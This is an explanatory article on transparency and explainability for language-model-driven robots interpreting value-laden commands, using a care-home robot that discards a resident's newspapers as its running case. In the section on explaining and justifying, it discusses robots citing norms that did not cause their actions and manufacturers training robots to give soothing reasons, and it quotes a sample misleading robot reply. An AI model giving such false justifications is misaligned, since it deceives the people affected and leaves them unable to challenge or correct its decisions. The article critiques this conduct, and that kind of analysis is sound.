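# Transparency and explainability requirements for robots that interpret value-laden instructions

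## What is a value-laden instruction, and what happens when a robot follows one?

A value-laden instruction is a command that nobody can carry out without judging what is good, proper, fair, valuable or harmful. People give each other such commands every day ("tidy up", "keep the visitors away from him"), and they now give them to robots. Transparency and explainability requirements are the rules, in statutes, technical standards and published statements of principle, under which a robot's makers and operators must be able to show what the robot did and why. When the command was value-laden, explaining why includes showing how the robot interpreted the words before it planned any action.

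The difficulty is fairly new. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes how older robots accepted a fixed library of labelled commands, each tied to a skill that a programmer had defined. Whoever wrote the "tidy" routine had already decided what tidy meant. A robot that runs on a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) accepts ordinary speech, so that judgement has to be made while the robot is working, and it may be hard to say whose judgement it was.

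Suppose a care home has a one-armed wheeled robot controlled through a language model. A resident's daughter tells it, "Clear the junk out of Dad's room before the visitors come." The room contains used tissues, an empty juice carton and stacks of old newspapers. Her father is sitting next to the newspapers, which he treasures. The robot could discard only the tissues and carton, discard the newspapers too, or store everything out of sight. All three readings fit the daughter's words, but the second would destroy something her father cannot replace.

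### Four difficulties in one sentence

"Clear out" is ambiguous because it can mean discard or move elsewhere. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings or referents. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot told to pick up "the apple" from a table with several apples on it. Ambiguity is often easy to remove. The daughter could add "into the bin" or "into the cupboard".

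"Clear" has one meaning here but no sharp boundary, so the command does not specify whether a cardigan on the chair or a half-finished crossword may stay. This is vagueness, and a choice between two options will not settle it. *Tidy Up the Table* (2023), a robotics paper on arranging objects, describes tidiness as a concept that people grasp readily but engineers struggle to write down as rules. It attributes part of this difficulty to conflicting criteria: grouping things by use puts a pencil beside a notebook, while lining them up by appearance puts it beside a fork. Sun and colleagues distinguish both problems from uncertainty, where the robot lacks a fact. For example, a robot that cannot see whether a toy car is under the table can drive round and look.

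The word "junk" presents a different problem because it both describes and evaluates. Father and daughter could agree on every visible fact about the newspapers (their age, the dust, how long since anyone opened them) and still disagree about whether they are junk. Sun and colleagues classify "this messy area" as vague because it lacks a clear boundary. "Junk" is vague too, but a clearer boundary would do little to settle this disagreement. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate thick. "Selfish", "cruel" and "tactful" are standard examples, while "good" and "wrong", which evaluate with little description, are thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 characterised thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether "junk" applies depends on what the objects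 are like, and if it does apply, that is already a reason to get rid of them.

Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation is part of such a word's meaning or only something speakers usually convey by using it. If it is part of the meaning, accepting the description "junk" means accepting the daughter's verdict. The father can then grant all the facts and refuse the word, as someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can refuse that word. If speakers only convey the evaluation, the robot could use "junk" to identify the things the daughter has in mind without adopting her verdict. According to the anti-disentangling argument, nobody can isolate the descriptive part of a thick concept well enough to apply it to new cases without grasping the evaluative point. If that is right, no checklist of features (old, worn, unused) will reliably pick out junk in a room the programmer never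 saw.

The fourth difficulty is conflict between people, which even perfect wording would not remove. If the daughter had said "Put Dad's newspapers in the recycling bin", the ambiguity and the thick word would be gone, but her father would still object. The robot would still need a rule about whose wishes govern the room. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) includes a very similar test scenario, in which a robot ordered to clear a storage area into bins for donation or disposal finds the owner absorbed in a box of personal mementos.

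Whether a command is value-laden depends on both its wording and what someone has already decided. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tests, the task "Tidy the room" comes with a household memory that specifies where each belonging goes and how to sort the waste. The robot still has plenty to do, but the value judgments have already been made. A care home could prepare a similar memory for each resident. It would then matter who wrote it, because that person would decide, for example, whether the resident's newspapers count as waste.

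### From speech to movement

The robot goes through five steps between the daughter's sentence and the arm's first movement: transcription, grounding, choice of a reading, planning and motion control. Real systems merge some of these steps. A vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and a verbal command into movements, merges nearly all of them. Listing the steps separately still helps show where a value judgement can enter unnoticed.

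Transcription turns sound into text. This is mostly harmless, but the system must also treat some speech as instruction and the rest as background. If the father says, "I'm still reading those," he is objecting, though he phrases it as a remark. *ElderBench* (2026), a study of how older adults instruct software agents on phones, classed 19% of their instructions as indirect speech, such as complaining that the sound is too low instead of asking for more volume. The baseline instructions contained none. The study covered phones, not robots, but a robot tuned to direct commands would probably act on the daughter's words and ignore her father's.

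Grounding links the words of a command to objects, places and actions in the robot's surroundings. Bossens and Evers (2022) write in *Trust in Language Grounding* that this requires a symbol (the word "book"), a concept, the objects themselves, and a method for deciding whether a given object falls under the concept. For "book", a camera and a trained classifier can supply the method. For "junk", there is nothing in the image to detect, but the software will usually return a result anyway. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem by telling a robot to "pack the criminal block in the brown box" when the blocks carried photographs of faces. No picture showed a criminal, so no choice could be correct, but the robot still chose blocks, and in aggregate its choices followed racial lines.

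Milder versions are common. If the image-describing software labels the newspapers "clutter" instead of "a collection of newspapers", the label partly decides how to treat them before any reasoning about the command begins. In *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, classify human instructions to a disaster-response robot. It did worse with synchronised camera images than with text alone, and often produced vague or hallucinated output. *VagueBench* (2026) found that when instructions replaced specific objects with abstract references, embodied agents struggled to work out which object was meant and frequently produced empty or incomplete plans. An empty plan is at least visible to the daughter, unlike a confident wrong guess about the newspapers.

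One would expect the value judgement to lie in the choice of a reading, and the evidence suggests that today's models bring strong defaults to that choice. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes each stage of a system for tidying surfaces. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists the objects in a photograph. A language model asks follow-up questions about each one, such as whether a toy car is an elaborate Lego construction that someone may want on display. The robot takes close-up pictures, the vision-language model uses them to answer the questions, and the language model chooses the most appropriate of five ways to tidy the object. To score these choices, the researchers had five people judge each of 308 objects from 70 real surfaces. On average, those people agreed 67% of the time. The researchers concluded that common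 sense may sometimes not be enough, and that a robot must then ask for the user's own preferences. They also cite evidence that language models' moral and social judgements match the beliefs of the population that produced their training data. A default of that kind may be reasonable for a stranger's desk, but it would miss the father's attachment to his newspapers.

Han and colleagues tested whether a home can override a robot's default by stating which value should come first. They gave ten vision-language models used in robotics 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several plausible actions that favoured different values. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with its default choice, a model picked a suitable action between 13% and 25% of the time, depending on the model. Random choice would have scored about 20%. Failure to recognise which action served which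 value explains only part of this, since accuracy stayed below 30% even when the model had identified the value correctly. The result should be discounted somewhat because eight of the ten models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the scenes are synthetic, and no robot carried out the actions. The weakness also looks fixable, since training one model on the task raised its score in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. But a care home that writes "respect residents' wishes" into a robot's standing instructions can't be sure from that sentence alone that the robot will act on it.

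Planning breaks the chosen reading into steps the robot can perform. In SayCan, an early system that Hunt and colleagues describe, a language model proposes suitable actions and the robot selects from a list of skills it has already learned. The list can carry a value judgement. If the robot has a skill for emptying things into a bin and none for packing a box, it will treat "clear out" as "discard", regardless of what the daughter wanted. Multiple-choice options can also carry a value judgement. In Kwon and colleagues' benchmark, the option for a chipped or cracked cup is to dispose of it, which is sensible unless the cup has sentimental value, for example as a wedding present.

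Finally, motion control turns each step into a path for the wheels and arm. Engineers usually have the software minimise a quantity, such as the length of the path. The factors they include in that quantity, and the weight they give each one, determine how close the arm may pass to a frail man's face and how much time the robot may spend lifting brittle paper gently.

A judgement made early in this sequence tends not to show up in later records. Suppose that grounding has already labelled the newspapers as junk. The planner's record will then list "pick up junk item 4, place in bin", and every later entry will show that the robot carried out a correct plan correctly. An account that starts at the planning stage would be accurate, but it would not explain why the newspapers were labelled as junk, which is what the father wants to know.

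### Transparency, explainability, interpretability and legibility

Researchers use these four words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) quotes one definition of transparency as roughly the opposite of unpredictability, and another as the robot offering explanations of its actions. The definitions below keep the ideas separate.

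A system is transparent if true information about what it is, does and did is available to those entitled to it. The care home's robot is transparent in this sense if the manager can retrieve a record of what it put in the bin, when, and on whose command. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft technical standard that also requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the person who receives it.

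Explainability is the extent to which the reasons for a system's particular behaviour can be stated in terms its audience understands. If the father can ask "Why did you take my papers?" and get an answer he can follow, the robot is at least partly explainable. Whether the answer gives the actual cause or defends the action is a separate question. The draft standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

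Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a system's workings without a separate explanation. A care manager can read the rule "discard an object only if it is food waste or its owner has agreed" and predict what follows from it. Nobody can read the billions of numerical weights in a language model that way, and Bossens and Evers list this low transparency as one of the two main disadvantages of neural networks for grounding. A robot can therefore be explainable, in that it produces clear sentences about its reasons, without being interpretable, which makes it hard to check those sentences against the process that moved its arm.

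Legibility concerns movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. They distinguish it from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. Imagine the robot's gripper holding a newspaper, with the recycling bin and a storage box standing side by side in front of it. The straight path to the box is the predictable one, but for the first half-metre it looks much like the path to the bin. A path that swings wide of the bin early on is longer and gives the goal away sooner. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the usual measure:

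Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the path, G* is the true goal, and P is the probability an observer would assign to that goal after seeing the path up to time t. The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments, and both integrals run over the whole movement. Dragan and Srinivasa derive P from Bayes' rule by assuming that observers expect efficient motion, so a goal becomes more probable when the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it. In their user studies, some exaggeration helped people read the goal, but exaggeration beyond a threshold confused them and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. Legibility also covers only the goal, so the father would learn sooner that his newspapers were heading for the bin, but not why.

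Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a 26-item questionnaire that measures how transparent a robot seems to people. Answers from 1,223 participants sorted into three factors: illegibility, explainability and predictability. Because the questionnaire measures perceived transparency, a robot that gave fluent but false reasons might well score highly on it. The researchers also warn that people may trust a robot too much or receive more explanation than they can use.

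### Who needs the information

Winfield and colleagues argue that no single form of transparency suits everyone, and the draft standard distinguishes five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The care-home case needs a slightly different list because "user" covers two people whose interests differ.

The person giving the instruction, here the daughter, needs to know how the robot has interpreted it, preferably while she can still correct it. The person affected, her father, needs to know what the robot is about to do with his things and how to stop it, explained in a way that suits his hearing and patience. A bystander, such as a visitor or a passing nurse, mainly needs to know that this is a robot, where it is going and whether it is recording.

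The operating organisation is the care home. The draft standard counts operators among those who apply it, not among the groups it is meant to inform. But the manager who has to answer the father's complaint probably did not build the robot and needs information from those who did. A certifier, who assesses the robot before it enters service, needs test evidence and technical documentation, and cares more about how the robot treats disputed property in general than about one afternoon's newspapers. An accident investigator needs a detailed timeline of one event, ideally with the internal decisions that led up to it. Lawyers use the information all the others have. A one-sentence explanation from the robot could serve the father but be nearly useless to the investigator.

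### What a body changes

If a chatbot misinterprets "junk", its user can delete the bad paragraph it writes, but the robot may clear a shelf of newspapers that can't be recovered once the recycling lorry has taken them. An explanation is therefore far more useful before the robot acts than afterwards.

Time is also short, because the robot has to finish before the visitors come and the father has perhaps a few seconds between seeing the arm move and losing the first stack. Hunt and colleagues discuss systems that gain time by generating a picture of the intended end state before they start, so that a person can step in if the robot has misinterpreted the instruction. This is a good idea, but a picture of the cleared room would look the same whether the newspapers were in the cupboard or in the bin. The preview would also have to show where things go.

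The robot's camera may also record the visitors as they come in, although they gave no command and never agreed to any terms of use. By default, the ten models that Han and colleagues tested tended to favour actions that served safety or fitted in with people's routines, and less often chose actions that protected privacy.

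## What would count as explaining how the robot read the command?

A care home could meet a loosely worded duty to explain without telling the father anything he can use. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a philosophical paper on automated decisions, argues that "meaningful information" and "an answer to a why-question" are too broad as tests. Saying only that an opaque system made the decision would technically satisfy both. So would saying "The software classified your newspapers as junk." A useful test has to specify what the answer must contain.

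### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, propose three criteria for robots that work among people. A causal account describes the processes inside the robot that produced the action, and the picture of its surroundings it acted on. A purposive account gives the goal and shows how it fits with the robot's other tasks, so that people can anticipate what the robot will do next. A normative account gives the social rules the robot considered, which matters most when it has broken one.

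Suppose the robot has thrown the father's newspapers into the recycling bin. The cause might be that its image software labelled them clutter and its planner sends clutter to the bin. The purpose was to get the room ready for visitors. The robot may have applied a norm about recycling paper and had none about residents' property.

Arnold and colleagues insist that all three accounts must match how the system actually works. No explanation can list every cause, but the causes it does list must be the actual ones. In their example, a robot drops something either because its gripper slipped or because it wrongly concluded that someone had told it to let go. An onlooker sees the same fall either way, but an engineer would have to fix different things. A reliable pattern can be used to predict something without explaining it. One can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle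 of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, if the care manager knew that the robot usually throws out old paper, she could better predict its behaviour, but she still wouldn't know why it does so.

Two incidents in the paper show what happens when robots don't give such accounts. In one, a robot was patrolling a boardwalk near Los Angeles to discourage littering when a fight broke out. A bystander pressed its buttons to summon the police, but the buttons didn't call anyone, and the robot continued on its rounds. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the robot could have stated its role and tasks and said that only an authorised city official could redirect it. That would have covered cause and purpose, but, as they note, the bystander wanted immediate help. It would have been more useful for the robot to say that it couldn't call the police.

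In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped on a dropped kerb to wait for the crossing light, which left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. A true causal and purposive account was easy to give, since the robot was waiting to cross. But it had no concept of blocking someone's way, so the only honest normative account was that no norm against doing so had played any part. The company promised to change the robot's map. These are anecdotes, and neither robot was interpreting a spoken command, but the Pittsburgh case closely parallels the one in the care home. A robot with no concept of a resident's property can explain every step it took and still be unable to address the father's complaint.

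### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about human explanation and drew four findings. One is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. "Why did you take my newspapers?" could mean "instead of leaving them", which is a question about how the robot read "junk". It could also mean "instead of putting them in the cupboard", which is about how it read "clear out". These questions need different answers. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) adds that people ask when their own beliefs would not have led them to expect the outcome, so the answer has to address what puzzled them. The father may assume that everyone in the building knows he keeps his papers, so the explanation needs to tell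 him that the robot had no record of it.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and whoever explains it picks a few causes, often with some bias. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) connects this to research on impression management, which is how people control information to influence how others see them. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, argue that robots have an advantage because they have no reputation to protect and can admit mistakes freely, but concede that the manufacturer does have one. A robot could therefore mislead while giving only true causes, if its maker has arranged for it to leave out the cause that the father would object to.

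Miller's third finding is that statistics alone make unsatisfying explanations. Telling the father that his newspapers had an 87% probability of being junk would not help him unless he also learned what the figure was based on. His last finding is that explanation is social, in that one person conveys understanding to another based on what the other needs to know. Scheutz and colleagues describe a robot without rear sensors that refuses to walk backwards. When a person assures it that the way is clear, it replies that it cannot know this "because I do not trust you". They suggest it could instead say that it accepts such facts only from specific people. Both replies are true, but the second is less insulting and more informative.

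### Explaining an action and justifying it

An explanation gives the robot's actual reasons for acting as it did, while a justification gives reasons why the action was right or permissible. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, illustrates the difference with a chess player who makes a move because it gives the board a pleasing balance. The move happens to be the best one available, so it was justified, but not by the player's reason, and the player's advice on the next move wouldn't be reliable. In the same way, the newspapers might have been mouldy and a danger to the father's lungs, and the manager could then defend throwing them out. But if the robot threw them out only because they looked old, that defence doesn't explain what it did, and the robot will also throw out old newspapers that are dry.

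Scheutz and colleagues want robots to be capable of what they call moral communication, which includes understanding when someone is blaming them and justifying their actions by moral principles. In one of their demonstrations, a person tells a robot to hand over a mug, and it refuses, saying that the mug belongs to Ravenna and it needs her permission. The robot has a stored fact about who owns the mug and a stored rule against using other people's things without permission. Its one-sentence answer both explains and justifies the refusal, because the fact and rule it reports are the ones that caused it to refuse.

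Arnold and colleagues say that citing a norm that was not the cause is "crass and manipulative", and they are right about the harm. Suppose the robot threw out the newspapers because it had labeled them "clutter", then tells the father that it was concerned for his safety. He will wrongly conclude that a safety problem prompted the robot to act and that it would have left a neater stack alone. He may also be slower to complain, since it feels ungrateful to object to someone's concern.

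"Manipulative" goes further than "misleading", however, and seems to require someone who chose the words for their effect. That describes a manufacturer that trains its robots to give soothing reasons, but not an engineer who sincerely believes that safety training shaped the robot's behaviour, even though the engineer misleads the father just as much. The manager can honestly cite a norm that played no part in the robot's behaviour, such as a fire rule against stacking paper beside a heater, if she offers it as her own justification and not as the robot's reason. A norm can also shape behaviour without any written rule, if developers trained a model on examples of people handling belongings with care. In that case, an honest explanation would tell the father how the developers trained it.

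A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend: nobody should present a norm as the robot's reason unless the robot would have acted differently without it. If either of two norms would have been enough, the test is to remove both. This standard is quite demanding, because Han and colleagues' results suggest that a robot could disregard "respect residents' wishes" in its standing instructions and still quote the sentence to the father afterwards. People also give plausible reasons that were not their real ones, and *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that legal institutions have to guard against persuasive but false explanations from any source. This is a reason to check the explanations of both people and robots, rather than to excuse the robot's.

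### What an explanation of a reading must contain

Because people ask contrastive questions, the explanation should include the readings the robot considered and the one it chose. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, likewise want robots to report what they did, why, and which alternatives they considered. The explanation should also include the evidence for the chosen reading, to meet the causal criterion, and the norms the robot applied, to meet the normative one.

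Evaluative words need more explanation. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that can be checked independently from those that can't. A biopsy can show whether software was right to call a mole cancerous, but no test can show whether it was right to call an applicant a "good candidate", because reasonable people disagree about the criteria. The criteria themselves therefore need judging. "Junk" is the same kind of label, so the explanation has to say whose standard the robot used: the daughter's, the father's, the care home's, or a default that the model absorbed from its training data.

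The explanation should also include any remaining doubt, since presenting a guess with confidence misrepresents it. Given Miller's finding about statistics, naming the missing fact ("I couldn't tell whether you still read them") will usually explain the doubt better than giving a percentage.

The last item is what would have changed the choice. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate its value with an imagined clinic that decides which chest-pain patients to fast-track. A simple score gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts a point for a clear non-cardiac cause. Patients with at least two points are fast-tracked. If a patient on 1.5 then gets a raised troponin result, the score rises to 2.5, and anyone can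 see why. When a doctor asks a chatbot whether a normal troponin result alone would reverse its advice, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues would reserve the word "explainability" for systems whose behaviour people can probe, check and repair. That may be too strict, since the father could learn something from a true account he couldn't test, but he can't protect his next pile of newspapers unless he can find out what would have saved the last one.

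For the discarded newspapers, a complete record might look like this:

| What the explanation must contain | In the care-home case |
|---|---|
| Readings considered | Discard only the tissues and carton; discard the newspapers too; store everything out of sight |
| Reading chosen | Discard the newspapers too |
| Evidence for it | The words "clear out" and "junk"; the papers' age; two weeks without anyone moving them |
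| Whose standard settled "junk" | The model's general default, with no information about the father's view |
| Norms applied | Paper goes in recycling; no rule about residents' property |
| Remaining doubt | Whether the father still wanted them |
| What would have changed the choice | A note in his care plan, or an objection from him |

Nobody should read all of this aloud to an upset man. If he asks why the robot took his papers, a good answer would be:

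> "Your daughter asked me to clear the junk out of your room. I counted the newspapers as junk because they were old and nobody had moved them for two weeks. I was guessing from what people generally throw away. I had no note that you keep them, and I didn't ask you. If you had told me, I would have left them. They're in the recycling bin by the kitchen until tomorrow morning."

A bad answer would be:

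> "I removed some clutter to keep your room safe and welcoming for your visitors. Your comfort is my priority."

The bad answer is shorter and friendlier, and some people might prefer it. But it uses "clutter" as a neutral description when that is the judgment the father disputes, and it cites safety and comfort, which had no part in the decision. It also gives him nothing to correct. The good answer makes the robot look worse because it exposes a poor decision, which is part of its purpose. But it is good only if it is true. A vision-language-action model may have no list of readings to report, and if the system never compared several readings, the first row of the record should show that.

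### Robbins's objection

Robbins thinks that a general principle requiring AI to be explicable, meaning able to give the reasons for its decisions, is a mistake. His 2019 argument has five steps:

1. The moral point of requiring an explanation is to keep a person in control, able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the decision.
2. An explanation gives that control only if the person can judge whether the considerations behind the decision were acceptable.
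3. To judge this, people must already know which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision.
4. If they know, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program, whose reasons are open to inspection from the start.
5. So a decision that needs an explanation does not need an opaque learned model, and nobody should give it to one.

In his example, a lender can see that an applicant's height is a bad reason to refuse a loan and that a high ratio of debt to savings is a good one. But a lender who knows this can write a rule using that ratio directly into the program.

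Robbins also argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. He also mentions an algorithm that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and reports that it is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators. Banning it because its decisions can't be explained would lead to more deaths. This argument seems right, and it applies to robots too. Nobody needs an explanation for each swerve in a corridor, but people do need one when a robot throws away a man's possessions.

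In the newspaper case, the objection supports a sensible rule. The care home could tell the robot to bin only food waste and used tissues, and to get the owner's agreement before binning anything else. That rule would have saved the newspapers, and everyone involved could understand it.

The fourth step is the weakest. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand. The care manager would reject "they looked old" and accept "he asked me to throw them out", yet she could not write a program covering every object in every room. If the anti-disentangling argument about thick concepts is correct, we should expect this with "junk". Robbins could answer that she should keep the cautious rule and put up with a less capable robot. But even the cautious rule depends on software that can recognise a used tissue, which in practice means a learned model,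 so the rule limits the opaque part of the system but does not remove it.

Another objection, from Robbins's 2025 paper, is that many methods explain one opaque model by means of a second. He compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without ever speaking to its members. If he is right, the father would be judging considerations that may never have influenced the robot. Babic and Cohen similarly argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that explainability often fails conditions it should meet before becoming a moral or legal requirement. These are serious objections to particular methods, but they don't show that the father has no claim to an accurate account. Robbins's own remedy is to avoid opaque models wherever people need to understand the reasons.

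Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, defends explanation more directly. People sometimes accept all the facts behind a decision but dispute the reasoning, which they can't do without knowing what it was. The father is in this position, since he agrees that the newspapers are old. But Buijsman requires only that people be able to explain the final decision, so opaque models can still play supporting roles. One of his examples is a health insurer whose software automatically pays straightforward claims and passes the rest to an employee. The employee decides without the software's help, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons.

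A care-home robot could work the same way, clearing used tissues by itself and leaving doubtful items to a person. This works only if the model's output is kept separate from the decision about whether to clear an item. Labelling a pile "junk" instead of "newspapers" nearly settles that decision.

### Whose standard counts when people disagree

Robbins directs the explanation at the person who uses the system, because the goal is that person's control. In the care home, this would be the daughter or the manager, and the man who lost his newspapers would come second. Robbins allows that people affected by a decision may need an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives both groups equal standing, arguing that explicability should support the autonomy of those who make decisions and give those who receive them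 good grounds for trust. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Cheon's view is a better fit for robots that act on other people's belongings.

An explanation can disclose whose standard the robot used, but it cannot show that this person had the authority to set it. Scheutz and colleagues list four things for a robot to check before it obeys: whether the speaker may give it orders, whether it can do the task, whether it has permission or an obligation to do it, and whether doing it would break a norm. In the mug demonstration, the speaker's general right to command the robot gives them no authority over Ravenna's mug. By the same reasoning, the daughter's right to send the robot to her father's room does not entitle her to dispose of his newspapers.

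This suggests that the daughter's use of "junk" is good evidence of which objects she means, but that her father's standard should decide what happens to those that are his. The care home's rules on hygiene and fire limit them both. Buijsman also draws on the view that a fair procedure gives the people affected a hearing even where the right result does not depend on it. On that view, the father should have his say before the robot touches the newspapers, even if everyone can guess what he will say.

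Ownership does not settle every case. If dementia has left the father unable to make such decisions, his daughter may hold legal authority over his affairs, though his distress at losing the papers would still matter. If he shares the room, his newspapers may be on his neighbour's side of it. The command "keep the visitors away from him" involves no property. The father may want company, his daughter may think him too tired, and a nurse may know that one of the visitors has flu. No general rule ranks these three people for every such command, so the care home has to decide whose judgement prevails on which subjects, and the robot's explanation should name the person whose judgement it followed.

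Naming that person can cause trouble. Scheutz and colleagues warn that a robot needs explicit principles about what it tells to whom, because a stranger who learns whom it trusts could impersonate that person. A more ordinary danger in a family is that the robot repeats an unkind remark, as the good answer above does when it tells the father that his daughter called things in his room junk. The robot could leave out that word and say that she asked it to clear the room, and he would still know whom to talk to. If it hid that the request came from her, he would take his complaint to the wrong person.

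## What do the trustworthy-AI frameworks ask for?

Since 2019, governments and international bodies have published sets of principles that AI systems should meet to deserve people's trust. All the main sets include transparency. Most have no legal force, but lawmakers have borrowed much of their vocabulary, and a company selling robots to care homes may well cite them in its brochure. The father's complaint about his newspapers is a fair test of these frameworks. If the care home followed one in full, would it owe him an explanation, and would that explanation cover how the robot interpreted "junk"?

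### From principles to a checklist

In 2018, the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements, and the fourth is transparency, which has three parts. Traceability means documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Explainability means being able to explain both the technical processes and the reasoning behind a decision. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Under the guidelines, people should also be able to demand a suitable explanation, at a level they can follow, when a system significantly affects their lives. The father could rely on this if losing a treasured collection counts as a significant effect.

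The High-Level Expert Group on AI then turned the requirements into questions for organisations to ask themselves. It published them as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The list is meant for organisations that develop, deploy, buy or use AI, so both the robot's maker and the care home could fill it in.

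The group writes in its introduction to the explainability questions that "those directly and indirectly affected" must, as far as possible, receive and understand an explanation, so that they can contest the decision. It then asks only two questions: did you explain the system's decisions to the users, and do you continuously survey the users to see whether they understand them? Elsewhere the list separates users from "subjects", the people a system affects. The daughter is a user and her father is a subject, so the care home could explain the robot's decision to her, check that she understood, and answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to him.

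This may be a drafting mistake, since the introduction clearly includes him. Other questions in the list explicitly mention subjects, including one on whether they know that an algorithm made a decision. He should therefore learn that an algorithm made the decision to discard his newspapers, even if nobody has to tell him why. But people tend to complete a checklist as written, and this one lets the care home leave him out of its explanations.

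Questions outside the explainability section help him more. One is whether the organisation can trace which model or rules led to a decision. A complete answer would have to trace the decision past the planner to the image software that labelled the newspapers as junk. Others concern a stop button, a way for subjects to report problems, and a procedure for handling results with a low confidence score. This procedure would catch a robot that was unsure about the newspapers, but not one that was confidently wrong. Another question is whether the organisation consulted representatives of older people about its definition of fairness. A care home could sensibly consult them about its definition of "junk" as well.

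The High-Level Expert Group on AI accepts that people can't always explain why a model produced a given output. When they can't, it suggests relying on traceability, auditing and clear information about what the system can do, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how severely an inaccurate output could affect "human life". The severity test suits a misread medical scan better than a discarded newspaper, because nobody's life was at risk in the father's room. Calling an output "inaccurate" also assumes that there was a correct answer, and there may not be one about what counts as "junk".

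The list is also purely voluntary. Its authors don't guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

### How much the explanation must contain

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which its member governments revised in May 2024. The Recommendation addresses "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it, so the care home is an AI actor. Stakeholders include anyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, so the father is one.

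The 2024 revision changed what he can expect. Under the OECD's original wording, people whom a system had harmed should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The new wording splits this in two:

- Everyone affected should get plain information about the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful".
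- People adversely affected should get information that enables them to challenge the output. This clause has no feasibility condition, but it no longer calls for the information to be plain or to cover the logic.

More people now qualify for a plain explanation, and the explanation can cover more. But a care home whose robot runs on an opaque model could say that explaining its logic isn't feasible. Because of the "and/or", it could also satisfy the wording by naming only the inputs, a spoken command and some camera images. The father's best argument is that information he can't follow doesn't enable him to challenge anything, so the second clause arguably requires plain language after all.

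The OECD also wants AI actors to keep decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries such as his complaint. OECD recommendations are political commitments. Governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to carry them out, but are not legally bound to. The OECD has since issued due diligence guidance for responsible AI.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers the father more. Under it, people should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms. They should also be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. This would give him someone to talk to, ideally before the recycling is collected. UNESCO also wants governments to write guidelines on human-robot interaction, with particular attention to robots that care for older people. But the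 recommendation is addressed mainly to governments and doesn't bind them, so he couldn't enforce it against the care home.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) comes from the US government's standards institute and is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It assigns a question to each of three terms. Transparency answers what happened, explainability answers how the system made a decision, and interpretability answers why it did so and what the result means to the user. For the newspapers, the answers might be:

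- **What:** the robot put three stacks of newspapers in the recycling bin at ten past two.
- **How:** the image software labelled them clutter, and the planner sends clutter to the bin.
- **Why:** the daughter wanted the room cleared for visitors, and the robot treated old things that nobody had moved as junk.

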